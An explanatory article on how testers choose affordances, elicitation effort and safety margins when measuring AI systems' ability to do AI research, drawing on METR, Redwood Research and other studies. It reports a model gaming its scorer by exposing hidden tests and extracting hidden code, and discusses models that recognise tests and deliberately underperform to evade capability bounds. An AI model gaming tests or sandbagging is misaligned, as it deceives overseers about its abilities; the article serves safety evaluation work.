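# Generous and realistic test conditions in assessments of dangerous AI research capability

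## What these tests measure, and what the tester has to decide

Tests of AI research capability measure how well an AI system does the work of building better AI systems: writing and repairing training code, planning experiments, running them, and deciding from the results what to try next. AI companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations run these tests, mostly on large language models, and companies use the results to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The tester has to decide how much computing power, time and help the system gets, and how many attempts it may make. Evaluators call these the system's affordances, a term that covers everything a test gives the system besides the task.

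In a generous setting, the tester chooses affordances to show the most the model could achieve. In a realistic setting, the tester chooses them to match a stated real use, which here is research inside an AI company. The same model can score very differently in the two settings.

### Why research ability counts as dangerous

Safety testers mostly look for abilities that do harm directly, such as skill at breaking into computers. Writing a faster training script does no direct harm, but if AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI systems, new generations may follow one another more quickly, and directly harmful abilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on the guidance of over 100 independent experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow,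 continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

Such a speed-up can be measured as uplift or as acceleration. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier reference period. A team can write twice as much code with AI and still improve its models at the old rate if its experiments have to wait for processors. Acceleration can also happen before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, argued that the February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, overlooked the possibility that acceleration could be substantial before that point.

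Developers turn the concern into a rule by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards or some other action. A tester can then err by judging a dangerous model safe (a missed danger) or a safe model dangerous (a false alarm). Some developers also keep a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold to allow for error and later gains in ability.

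### How a test runs

Testers cannot directly measure whether a model would speed up AI progress, so they use substitute tasks. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, describes the usual process. Evaluators identify the ways a system could cause harm, design a proxy task for each, try to get the model to do the tasks, and trigger some action, such as withholding the release, if the model succeeds.

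One possible proxy is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as little time as possible. METR (2026) sees value in such challenges because they resemble real AI research and because a long record of human entries gives a rough idea of how much effort each improvement took.

After choosing a task, the tester needs a scaffold, the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than the model. This is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, training or more computation.

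In the test itself, the agent (the model plus its scaffold) works on a machine that holds the task's files and software. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR launches six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. A program usually scores them. Staff then look for runs where the agent gained points through a loophole, check whether the token budget was large enough, and rescore where necessary. In theory the runs take a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

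The tester also has to decide how to turn the results into a number. The single-run score is the average result of one attempt, with no choice among attempts. Best-of-k is the score of the best of k independent attempts, and it requires a selector (a hidden scorer, a test, a model or a person) to pick that attempt. METR's headline figure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and affordances as the agents. It then fits a curve of the model's success against the human times and finds the point where the curve passes 50 per cent.

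That summary leaves out a lot. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would mainly help on the tasks with mixed results.

### The affordances, one by one

In a survey of ability metrics, METR (2026) writes an agent's score as s(x), a function of expenditure x, which can be money, time or tokens. A test with one fixed budget measures one point on that curve. The choice of budget hardly matters where the curve is flat, but it partly determines the score where the curve climbs.

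How much scores rise with more inference compute varies widely from task to task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured the effect on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. None of them tests AI research, so the figures in the list below give only a rough idea of how large the effect might be there.

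- Computation for the model's own reasoning lets an agent work longer and correct itself. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark (though on a sample of only 12 problems). On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.
- Computation for experiments decides how many ideas an agent can try out and at what scale. METR's survey holds that the cost of running experiments belongs in x along with the cost of the model.
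- A time limit cuts off unfinished work, and it costs most where each experiment runs for hours. An agent that knows its limit can plan for it, so a tester who keeps the limit secret may get a lower score.
- Better tools and a better scaffold remove failures that have little to do with research skill, such as losing track of earlier results once the model's working memory is full.
- Data and internet access save the agent from rediscovering what others know. They can also inflate a score, if somebody has posted the solution.
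- Feedback allows an agent to go on searching after a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions added about 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right, and about 9 when it did not.
- Human help can rescue a run that has gone down a blind alley, though the score then belongs to the person and the model jointly.
- More attempts raise the best result and leave the average where it was. Whether anyone can use the best result depends on the selector.

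### Three quantities behind one score

Let s(c) be the average score a model would get under conditions c, where c covers every affordance in the list, including any selection among attempts. "What the model can do" could then mean any of three quantities.

The ceiling is the highest s(c) over all the conditions that anyone could arrange with any amount of effort, including scaffolds that nobody has written yet. Performance in use is s(c) under the conditions of a stated use. The test score is an estimate, from a few runs, of s(c) under the conditions the tester set up. The tester can observe only the test score. The tester has to argue that further effort would add little in order to infer the ceiling from that score, and that the test conditions match the conditions of use in order to infer performance in use.

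Philosophers of ability have drawn similar distinctions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a view they attribute to most practitioners, that a model is able to do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions. They contrast this general ability with a "deployment-specific" one, for which the evaluator keeps fixed whatever is fixed in real use and varies only the rest. In their example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce the forbidden text, but the filtered chatbot can't produce it.

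The ceiling is not sharply defined, because it is unclear how much a tester can change a model before it becomes a different model. Harding and Sharadin say that a model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, is strictly speaking a new model. But they accept that if a little fine-tuning is enough to bring out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

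If a model counts as having an ability when suitable conditions for it exist, then one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds is enough to establish the ability, while a failure rules out only the set that was tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound on what the system can do, but adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. So if a model succeeds when given forty attempts and an exact scorer, this shows that it can do the task under those conditions, but a research team without such a scorer might not get the same result.

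Even the lower bound needs some care, because a model can succeed by luck or from memory. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset meant to test causal reasoning. They propose varying the task, both in ways that should change the answer and in ways that should not, and checking whether the model's output changes accordingly. Memorisation is a risk in tests of AI research too, since a model that reproduces a published speedrun record has not shown that it can find the next improvement.

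A failure is informative only on the assumption, roughly, that testers who tried this hard would have seen the ability if the model had it. *Declare and Justify* points out that evaluators usually leave this assumption unstated when they infer from their own failure that the ability is unlikely. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* states the assumption more exactly. Testers stand in for the people who will later use the model, and their failure bounds the risk only if they are at least as dangerous as those people. For research ability, the testers must get as much out of the model as a company's own engineers will.

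In many actual tests, there are reasons to doubt that a low score means the model lacks the ability. In the cybersecurity data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models' success rates on 71 hacking exercises were still rising at the cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, so the models might have solved some of the remaining exercises with more tokens. More effort by the tester may not settle the question either. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that holds back in a test gets the same low score as one that lacks the ability.

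### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A company tests how much a new model can speed up a script that takes 100 minutes to train a small language model to a fixed quality. A skilled researcher, given a week, saves 20 minutes, and the company has set its capability threshold at that level. The tester runs the model in three settings.

| Setting | What the model gets | Minutes saved |
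|---|---|---|
| Bare | Simple scaffold, one processor, four hours, no internet; average of six runs | 4 |
| Lab-like | The company's own scaffold and code, eight processors, two days, a researcher who answers questions; average of six runs | 15 |
| Generous | Scaffold tuned to the task, one processor, two days, exact score after every submission; best of 40 runs | 27 |

The company's safety officer concludes from the 27 that the model has crossed the threshold. She isn't reassured that nobody at the company works this way today, because nothing prevents them from starting tomorrow. If she had seen only the bare result, she would have passed the model without further review.

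A forecaster wants to know how much faster the company's research will go next year. The 27 is misleading for him because most research questions come without an exact scorer, so he starts from the 15. He also needs to know what improvements cost. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1 per cent of improvement in the real NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent's improvement is of little use to his forecast until he can compare its full cost, including processors, with a figure like that.

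A journalist has a press release with the best result from 40 runs, and writes that the model does more in two days than a researcher does in a week. But the 40 runs took 80 days of machine time in total, and the average run saved only 11 minutes. A rival paper obtains the bare result and reports that AI is nowhere near human researchers. Both stories use correct figures but leave out the test conditions.

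Suppose the company's engineers then put the model to work. They give the agents 500 processors over a weekend and the records of every unpublished experiment from the past year, and the agents save 34 minutes. This ordinary use beat the generous test because the tester, though generous with attempts and feedback, had far less computing power to give and no unpublished records.

"Generous" and "realistic" therefore describe the tester's aims rather than two ends of one scale, and the tester can raise or lower each affordance separately. Reproducing the conditions inside a well-equipped company may take more computing power than an outside tester provides in its most generous setting. METR (2024) allowed for this in its early guidelines on elicitation, which supplied some baseline agents and said that METR expected AI companies to have "significantly better agents" of their own.

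## The case for generous settings

It takes more evidence to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can, because a failed test shows only that the model failed under the conditions the tester set up. The argument for generous settings starts from this difference and has four steps.

1. The test has to rule out danger, so that a low score allows the company to go ahead without stronger safeguards.
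2. Ruling out danger takes an upper bound, a level of performance that the model will not exceed in use.
3. A failed test gives such a bound only if the testers put in at least as much effort and skill as anyone who will later use the model.
4. Testers can't know how hard later users will try, so they should give themselves an advantage, such as more attempts, better tools or a version of the model that never refuses.

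*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, already includes a criterion on whether a developer's elicitation is thorough enough to match that of potential attackers. One policy scored 75 per cent on it. Its developer had committed to scaling its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models, but gave little detail on what it assumed those resources to be.

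Many of the actors who might use a model to develop malware or biological weapons are outsiders with limited means, but those who would use one for AI research are the company's own engineers. They can retrain the model, rewrite its scaffold and run it on thousands of processors. A tester would struggle much more to gain an advantage over these engineers than over a lone criminal.

### Stand-ins for the user and for the model

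Redwood Research describes a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on some measure of the risk from a particular model in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) the model plants in company code each month. Since nobody can run the real deployment in advance, the tester replaces whoever or whatever might cause the harm with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous.

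In human-bounding elicitation, a red team plays the attacker, prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding the model as a malicious user might. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. Whether the contractors' results set an upper limit on what the terrorists could do with the model depends mostly on how the two groups compare in labour and skill, and the contractors probably have the advantage. Both groups can read the same published methods, so the contractors don't need to outdo everyone who tinkers with open models.

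A model may do better in use than in a test because something in the real inputs triggers behaviour that the test inputs did not. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the tester therefore substitutes a version of the model that represents the worst it might plausibly do, built for example by fine-tuning the model on tasks that resemble the dangerous one. To justify this substitute, the tester has to argue that the training removed whatever made the model score below its ability, and comparing labour does not help with that. The cause could be deliberate underperformance, a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating humans where a less human method works better.

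Suppose five evaluators spend two weeks testing an AI's research ability to estimate what 500 engineers could get from it in a year. The engineers have thousands of times more labour, so a failure by the evaluators puts only a very loose upper limit on what the engineers could achieve, unless the evaluators have something the engineers lack or the engineers would soon stop finding improvements. The developer could narrow the gap by putting its best engineers on the red team. The engineers' methods will also keep improving after the test, so Redwood Research treats a bound as valid only for a fixed deployment and proposes that the developer repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods advance.

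### Which failures to forgive

Even a well-funded tester can't try everything that later users might. METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all of that work. The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, gives the model the best scaffold available, and then reads the failed runs and sorts them into three kinds.

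| Kind of failure | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left; the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix the fault and run again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept; it cannot make use of something it read earlier | Try to cure it on the development tasks, then let remaining failures stand |
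| Tradeoff | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or cure the main types on the development tasks and let the rest stand |

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability, and the same small fix works on nearly every task. A later user could make that fix in about a day, so a score that counts the failure would understate what the model can do for that user. Testers are meant to match the effort of later users, so they should forgive such failures. Forgiving them also makes it harder for a company to cheat by tuning a model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping the ability.

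METR suggests identifying spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct the failure, and whether it recurs in the same direction. Training can correct an agent's habit of always underestimating how hard tasks are, whereas a mix of overestimates and underestimates reflects poor judgement.

The evaluator works through the failures on the development tasks until no spurious ones remain. She can stop once she has dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. She runs the final test only after this. A third party can check the procedure by reading the transcripts of the runs that still count as failed.

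The guidelines also favour high scores in other ways. If several versions of the agent exist, evaluators use the best one. They may leave out faulty runs, but not in a way that lowers the total. A surprisingly high score alone is not enough to show that a model has memorised the answer. METR worried that evaluators would dismiss inconvenient successes as flukes, so it recommended changing and re-running a task only where there is a clear bug, or where a repeated human trial shows that the task has become much easier.

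A capability estimate can depend on how suspicious successes are scored. In a 2026 case reported in eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR detected a higher rate of test exploitation in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR's standard method counts such runs as failures and gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. The higher figure is a poor upper bound on research skill because it partly measures skill at defeating a scorer.

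METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It then tried the scheme on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a simple scaffold and 77 tasks that included training classifiers and speeding up code for graphics processors. Annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs, so about half of the failures looked like faults that somebody else could fix.

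In a small follow-up, METR took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to that point and sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Of the six that still failed, three did so because the agent began repeating the same action.

Ten hand-picked runs are weak evidence for any general rate, but the result suggests that the permitted treatments are not equivalent. Counting all ten runs as successes would have credited the model with six that it went on to fail. That may be acceptable if the main worry is missing a danger, and the repetition may itself be a fixable fault. An evaluator who wants an accurate estimate should patch the fault and let the run continue.

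### The scheme applied to one machine-learning run

Suppose an agent gets one processor and two days to speed up the 100-minute training script from the invented example above, where the threshold was a saving of 20 minutes. After three hours, the agent writes that it will wait for a person to approve its plan, then submits the script unchanged and gets a raw score of zero.

The evaluator reads the transcript and classifies this as a spurious failure. Nobody was there to approve anything, and METR lists waiting for confirmation and giving up early among the behaviors that a small fix can remove. She adds a line to the scaffold saying that nobody will reply and that 45 hours remain, then rewinds the run and lets it continue.

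The agent now finds some real improvements, but it tests every small edit with a full training run. It has time for only 27 runs and uses them all before it reaches its most promising idea. Shorter runs would have helped here, but they would mislead on other tasks, where some changes show their value only late in training, so the choice of run length is a tradeoff. The evaluator saw the same habit on the development tasks and wrote a prompt to correct it, but the prompt's effect did not carry over to this task, and she lets the failure stand.

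The agent also discards a useful change because the only run that included it did slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. METR lists poor reasoning about probabilities as a real failure, so she leaves this mistake alone too. The final score is a saving of 9 minutes.

A colleague objects to the last decision because anyone could add a sentence to every prompt telling the agent to repeat a measurement before rejecting a change, and METR classes failures caused by a lack of generally useful advice as spurious. If the evaluator accepts this, she has to patch the run again, and the score might rise to 15 or 25. The guidelines don't settle the matter, and the choice could determine whether the model falls above or below the threshold. Counting the run as a success wouldn't avoid the problem, because she would have to say how many minutes a successful run would have saved.

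### Whether a failed test can set a bound at all

Barnett and Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, agree that evaluators would have to outperform attackers. But they argue that a failed test cannot establish an upper bound on a system's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of one class of software flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting such flaws. Another team then built a new scaffold, called Project Naptime, and with it the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when it had several.

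*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on its autonomy and AI research tasks, neither model beat the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception. Where the danger is misuse by people, evaluators need to find only the abilities that people can bring out, and they could in principle stay ahead of attackers if they had tools and access that attackers lack. They might fine-tune the model for the dangerous task or use a version without safety training, as long as the company prevents anyone from stealing the model's weights. The exception doesn't cover a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator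 discovered.

This exception doesn't apply well to research ability. As long as engineers direct the agents, the evaluator only needs to set an upper limit on what those engineers can get the agents to do. That is still difficult, because the company can't withhold the weights from its own research staff. They can use any tool or training method that the evaluator uses, and they have more time to improve it.

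One reply is that a company can act on a probability without having a proof. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a failure to find harm should change a tester's belief. The paper is about harmful outputs, but the formula carries over to other abilities. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure brings out the ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the probability that it seems to find the ability in a model that lacks it. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the tester should multiply the odds of danger by

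((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose the odds of danger are even at the start. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, one failed campaign lowers the probability of danger from 50 to 10 per cent. If a weaker team would find the ability only three times in ten, so that q₁ is 0.3, its failure lowers the probability only to about 44 per cent. More effort raises q₁, so a failure after more effort is better evidence of safety. This is a more modest argument for generous settings, since it doesn't require the tester to reach the model's ceiling.

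Kaur also calculates how much evidence is enough. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 to 100. Two failed campaigns by the stronger team lower the odds to 1 to 81, which is not quite enough, and a third lowers them to 1 to 729.

Generosity can also weaken the evidence. If a procedure succeeds with nearly every model, dangerous or not, one failure is weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign with the sharper procedure. A setting with forty attempts and an exact scorer may well come close to this if it lets models that would be little use in research reach the threshold by luck. It would also raise more false alarms, which are harmful too.

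The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of q₁. To measure q₁, the tester has to run the procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that developers routinely construct such models but almost never report the result. METR's guidelines suggest a similar check with a "password-locked" model, trained to perform badly unless it is given a password. A good procedure should give the model the same score with and without the lock.

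The campaigns must also be independent. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and requires each campaign to start afresh. Even then, teams may all make the same mistake. Ten teams using the original CyberSecEval set-up would probably all have reported something close to 5 per cent, and the formula would have assigned near certainty to a wrong result.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed tests can't prove that an ability is absent, but a company can still use them to make decisions. It would have to publish its estimate of q₁ and explain why its testers would have found what its engineers will find.

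### When the model holds back

The argument so far assumes that the model tries, but a model may underperform on purpose. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), behaviour alone gives no upper bound on ability unless the model cooperates. Pushing the model harder does not remove this limit, though a more discerning evaluator can. In Kaur's terms, a tester who measures q₁ on a cooperative model will overestimate it for an uncooperative one, so a failure is weaker evidence of inability than the formula suggests.

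Extra attempts, tokens and processors therefore do little to restore the bound, but further training may do more. Redwood Research describes fine-tuning the model on tasks like those in the test, with a training signal that penalises poor performance. If the model also holds back during training, this should remove the habit. A model that holds back on only a few tasks may show a suspicious dip in its scores, while ordinary training will probably remove the behaviour from one that holds back on many. Research skill is a fairly favourable case for the tester, because a model that hid it across the board would have to keep doing so while many engineers at its company tried to make it better at research.

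Fine-tuning also has weaknesses. Human demonstrations can't teach a model to show abilities that humans lack, and they may teach it worse methods than it would have found for itself. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on imitation, but a model could defeat it by never trying the strategies that would earn a high reward.

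### No scaffold brings out the most in every model

Even with a cooperative model, a tester can't choose the most generous setting in advance, because a change that helps one model can make another do worse. The clearest example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. An agent gets the paper but not its authors' code, and has to write a program that regenerates the findings. A language model grades the work against detailed criteria drawn up with the papers' authors, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

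The main scaffold let an agent stop at any time within a 12-hour limit. Most models stopped early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. Starace and colleagues therefore tried a second scaffold that removed the option to stop and told the agent to work in small steps.

| Model | Free to stop early | Must use the full time |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
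| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

Switching to a scaffold with new prompts and no option to stop nearly doubled o1's score and cut Claude's by almost a quarter, which reversed their order. A tester who used only the new scaffold would have underrated Claude, even though forcing an agent to keep working seems more generous. Starace and colleagues suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have regained its lead if they had kept the old prompts and removed only the option to stop. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score by only 1.6 points, less than the change of scaffold did. They did not regard any of these scores as the models' upper limit.

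These are old models, and newer ones might depend less on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Jason Starace, 2026; not the Starace of *PaperBench*) tested this by running five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it began.

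On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 per cent correctly with the simple loop and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, its best and worst scaffolds were only 3 points apart. The best scaffold also varied from model to model, though the choice hardly mattered for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the harder questions with the plan-first scaffold, at 86 per cent, but the same scaffold lowered the small Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the easier questions to about 23 per cent.

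The 28-point gap for Opus calls for some caution because it leaves out runs affected by a software fault at the provider, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong. The simple loop also had different tools, so the scaffold's structure may not account for all the difference. Jason Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, and GAIA does not test AI research. Even so, Opus was the most capable Claude model in the comparison and had the largest gap on the harder questions, so testers can't count on the gap shrinking as models improve.

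A generous test therefore has to include a search over scaffolds for each new model. METR's advice to run several versions of the agent and keep the best allows for this, but the search is expensive. Starace and colleagues put the cost of one 12-hour run of o1 at about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the full set. At that price, running three scaffolds three times each would cost $72,000 for one model, before grading, and a tester with a fixed budget must cut repeats to add scaffolds.

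## Safety margins for improvements made after testing

A developer can keep improving a model for months after its test. It can allow for this with a safety margin, strengthening its safeguards while the measured result is still some way below the capability threshold. METR suggested such a margin in an example evaluation protocol, to cover both the developer's own progress before the next test and the efforts of outsiders, particularly if they steal the model's weights. Deciding how large the margin should be is much harder.

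### How a finished model improves

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that raise a language model's performance after pretraining, the expensive run in which it learns from vast amounts of text. It sorts them into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

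Engineers at an AI company can improve a model after it has passed its test. They might connect a research agent to the company's records of old experiments, fine-tune it on transcripts of successful projects, or let it use ten times as many tokens on each problem. Some gains also come from users, who learn by trial and error which instructions work and share them. None of these improvements requires a new pretraining run, so a rule that requires new tests only after such a run would not cover them.

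A newer model can also improve an older one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker models to use on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what somebody believes or wants. The best scaffolds corrected about 83 per cent of the weaker models' errors. Most of the remaining errors were on tasks that involved several layers of belief and deception, or working out a person's goal. The strong models could not reduce the reasoning in these tasks to rules. Theory of mind is very different from machine-learning research, but a company could use the same method to upgrade research agents that it tested a year earlier.

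### METR's 2024 study

METR made an early attempt to measure such gains in 2024, with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Most of them tested programming, system administration, question answering or numerical estimation, and only one was a machine-learning experiment, which involved fine-tuning an image classifier on pictures of food. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. Success rates had levelled off by that point.

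METR compared six GPT-4 agents. The first three shared a basic scaffold with only a command line and Python, but each ran on a different version of the model. One used the raw pretrained model, one used OpenAI's first release, and one used the June 2023 update. Differences among these three came from OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other three agents kept the June model and changed the scaffold. One used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, and the next added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. In the last, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, selected one.

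| GPT-4 agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model, basic scaffold | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 model, basic scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 model, all tools, eight proposed actions per step | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own scaffold work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two open-source alternatives, AutoGPT and a LangChain agent, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold on the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold could easily reduce performance. METR tentatively concluded that it would be hard to make a model much more capable once its developer had competently trained it to act as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

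METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, it had picked tasks of a difficulty likely to separate these particular agents, and had kept some task families only after seeing a similar agent succeed at least once. Second, it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the starting figure of 5 per cent was probably too low.

The estimates might also be too low for other reasons. OpenAI had probably optimised its models less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which could leave more easy gains. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had also put less effort into the GPT-3.5 agents, which may have exaggerated the gap between the two models and made the gains from elicitation look small by comparison.

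Restricted access to the model is the most serious of these problems for setting a margin on research ability, because a company's own engineers have the weights. Also, only one task tested machine learning, and it carried only 1 per cent of the total score. The study is stronger evidence that testers should start from a properly trained model than for any particular margin.

### Gains expressed as training compute

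A gain of 8 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 8 points on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. Let C′ be the computation needed to train a model that scores p* without the enhancement. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

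A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the computation.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the published results often supported only a lower bound on a technique's gain. For example, GPT-3.5 with a scaffold called LATS, which searches through many partial solutions, beat plain GPT-4 on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. For some techniques they could interpolate. In one mathematics study, training a verifier on human checks of every reasoning step raised the score by 8 points, while 200 times more training computation raised it by 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, the gain from the checks is equivalent to multiplying training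 computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Enhancement | Estimated gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some factual and mathematical tests | About 0.1% of training compute |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times the computation per answer |
| Searching through partial solutions (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times the computation per answer |
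| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% of training compute, and 200 times the computation per answer |

Most techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run.

The measure has a serious flaw, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. If extra training computation barely improves performance on a test, the measure assigns an enormous gain to even a modest enhancement. In the extreme case, no amount of pretraining lets a language model browse the web without a scaffold, so the gain from adding one has no meaningful value. This problem affects many agent scaffolds, which are the enhancements that matter most for research ability. Researchers also tend to report results on the tests where their techniques work best.

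In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, used these figures to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They scaled each gain down to a guess for an average task, and cut the figure for step-by-step reasoning to about 3 because later data on better-trained models showed smaller improvements. They then had to combine techniques that partly do the same job. They ranked the five categories by total gain, from C₀ down to C₄, and gave each one less weight than the category before it:

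total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

With M set at 0.6, the combined gain grew about tenfold a year. Lifland and colleagues considered values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which correspond to growth of 4 to 40 times a year. The size of the combined gain is even more sensitive to M. By late 2023 their five category totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which the formula turns into a combined gain of about 1,200 if M is 0.3, 45,000 if it is 0.6, and 2.4 million if it is 0.8.

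Lifland and colleagues cautioned against taking the trend too seriously. They also expected the gains on any one model to run out, since no enhancement would make GPT-2, an early and very weak model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended that later work measure performance directly. This is sensible advice for setting a margin, because thresholds concern what a model can do, and a tenfold gain in equivalent computation may not lengthen the model's time horizon tenfold.

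### What recent agents gain

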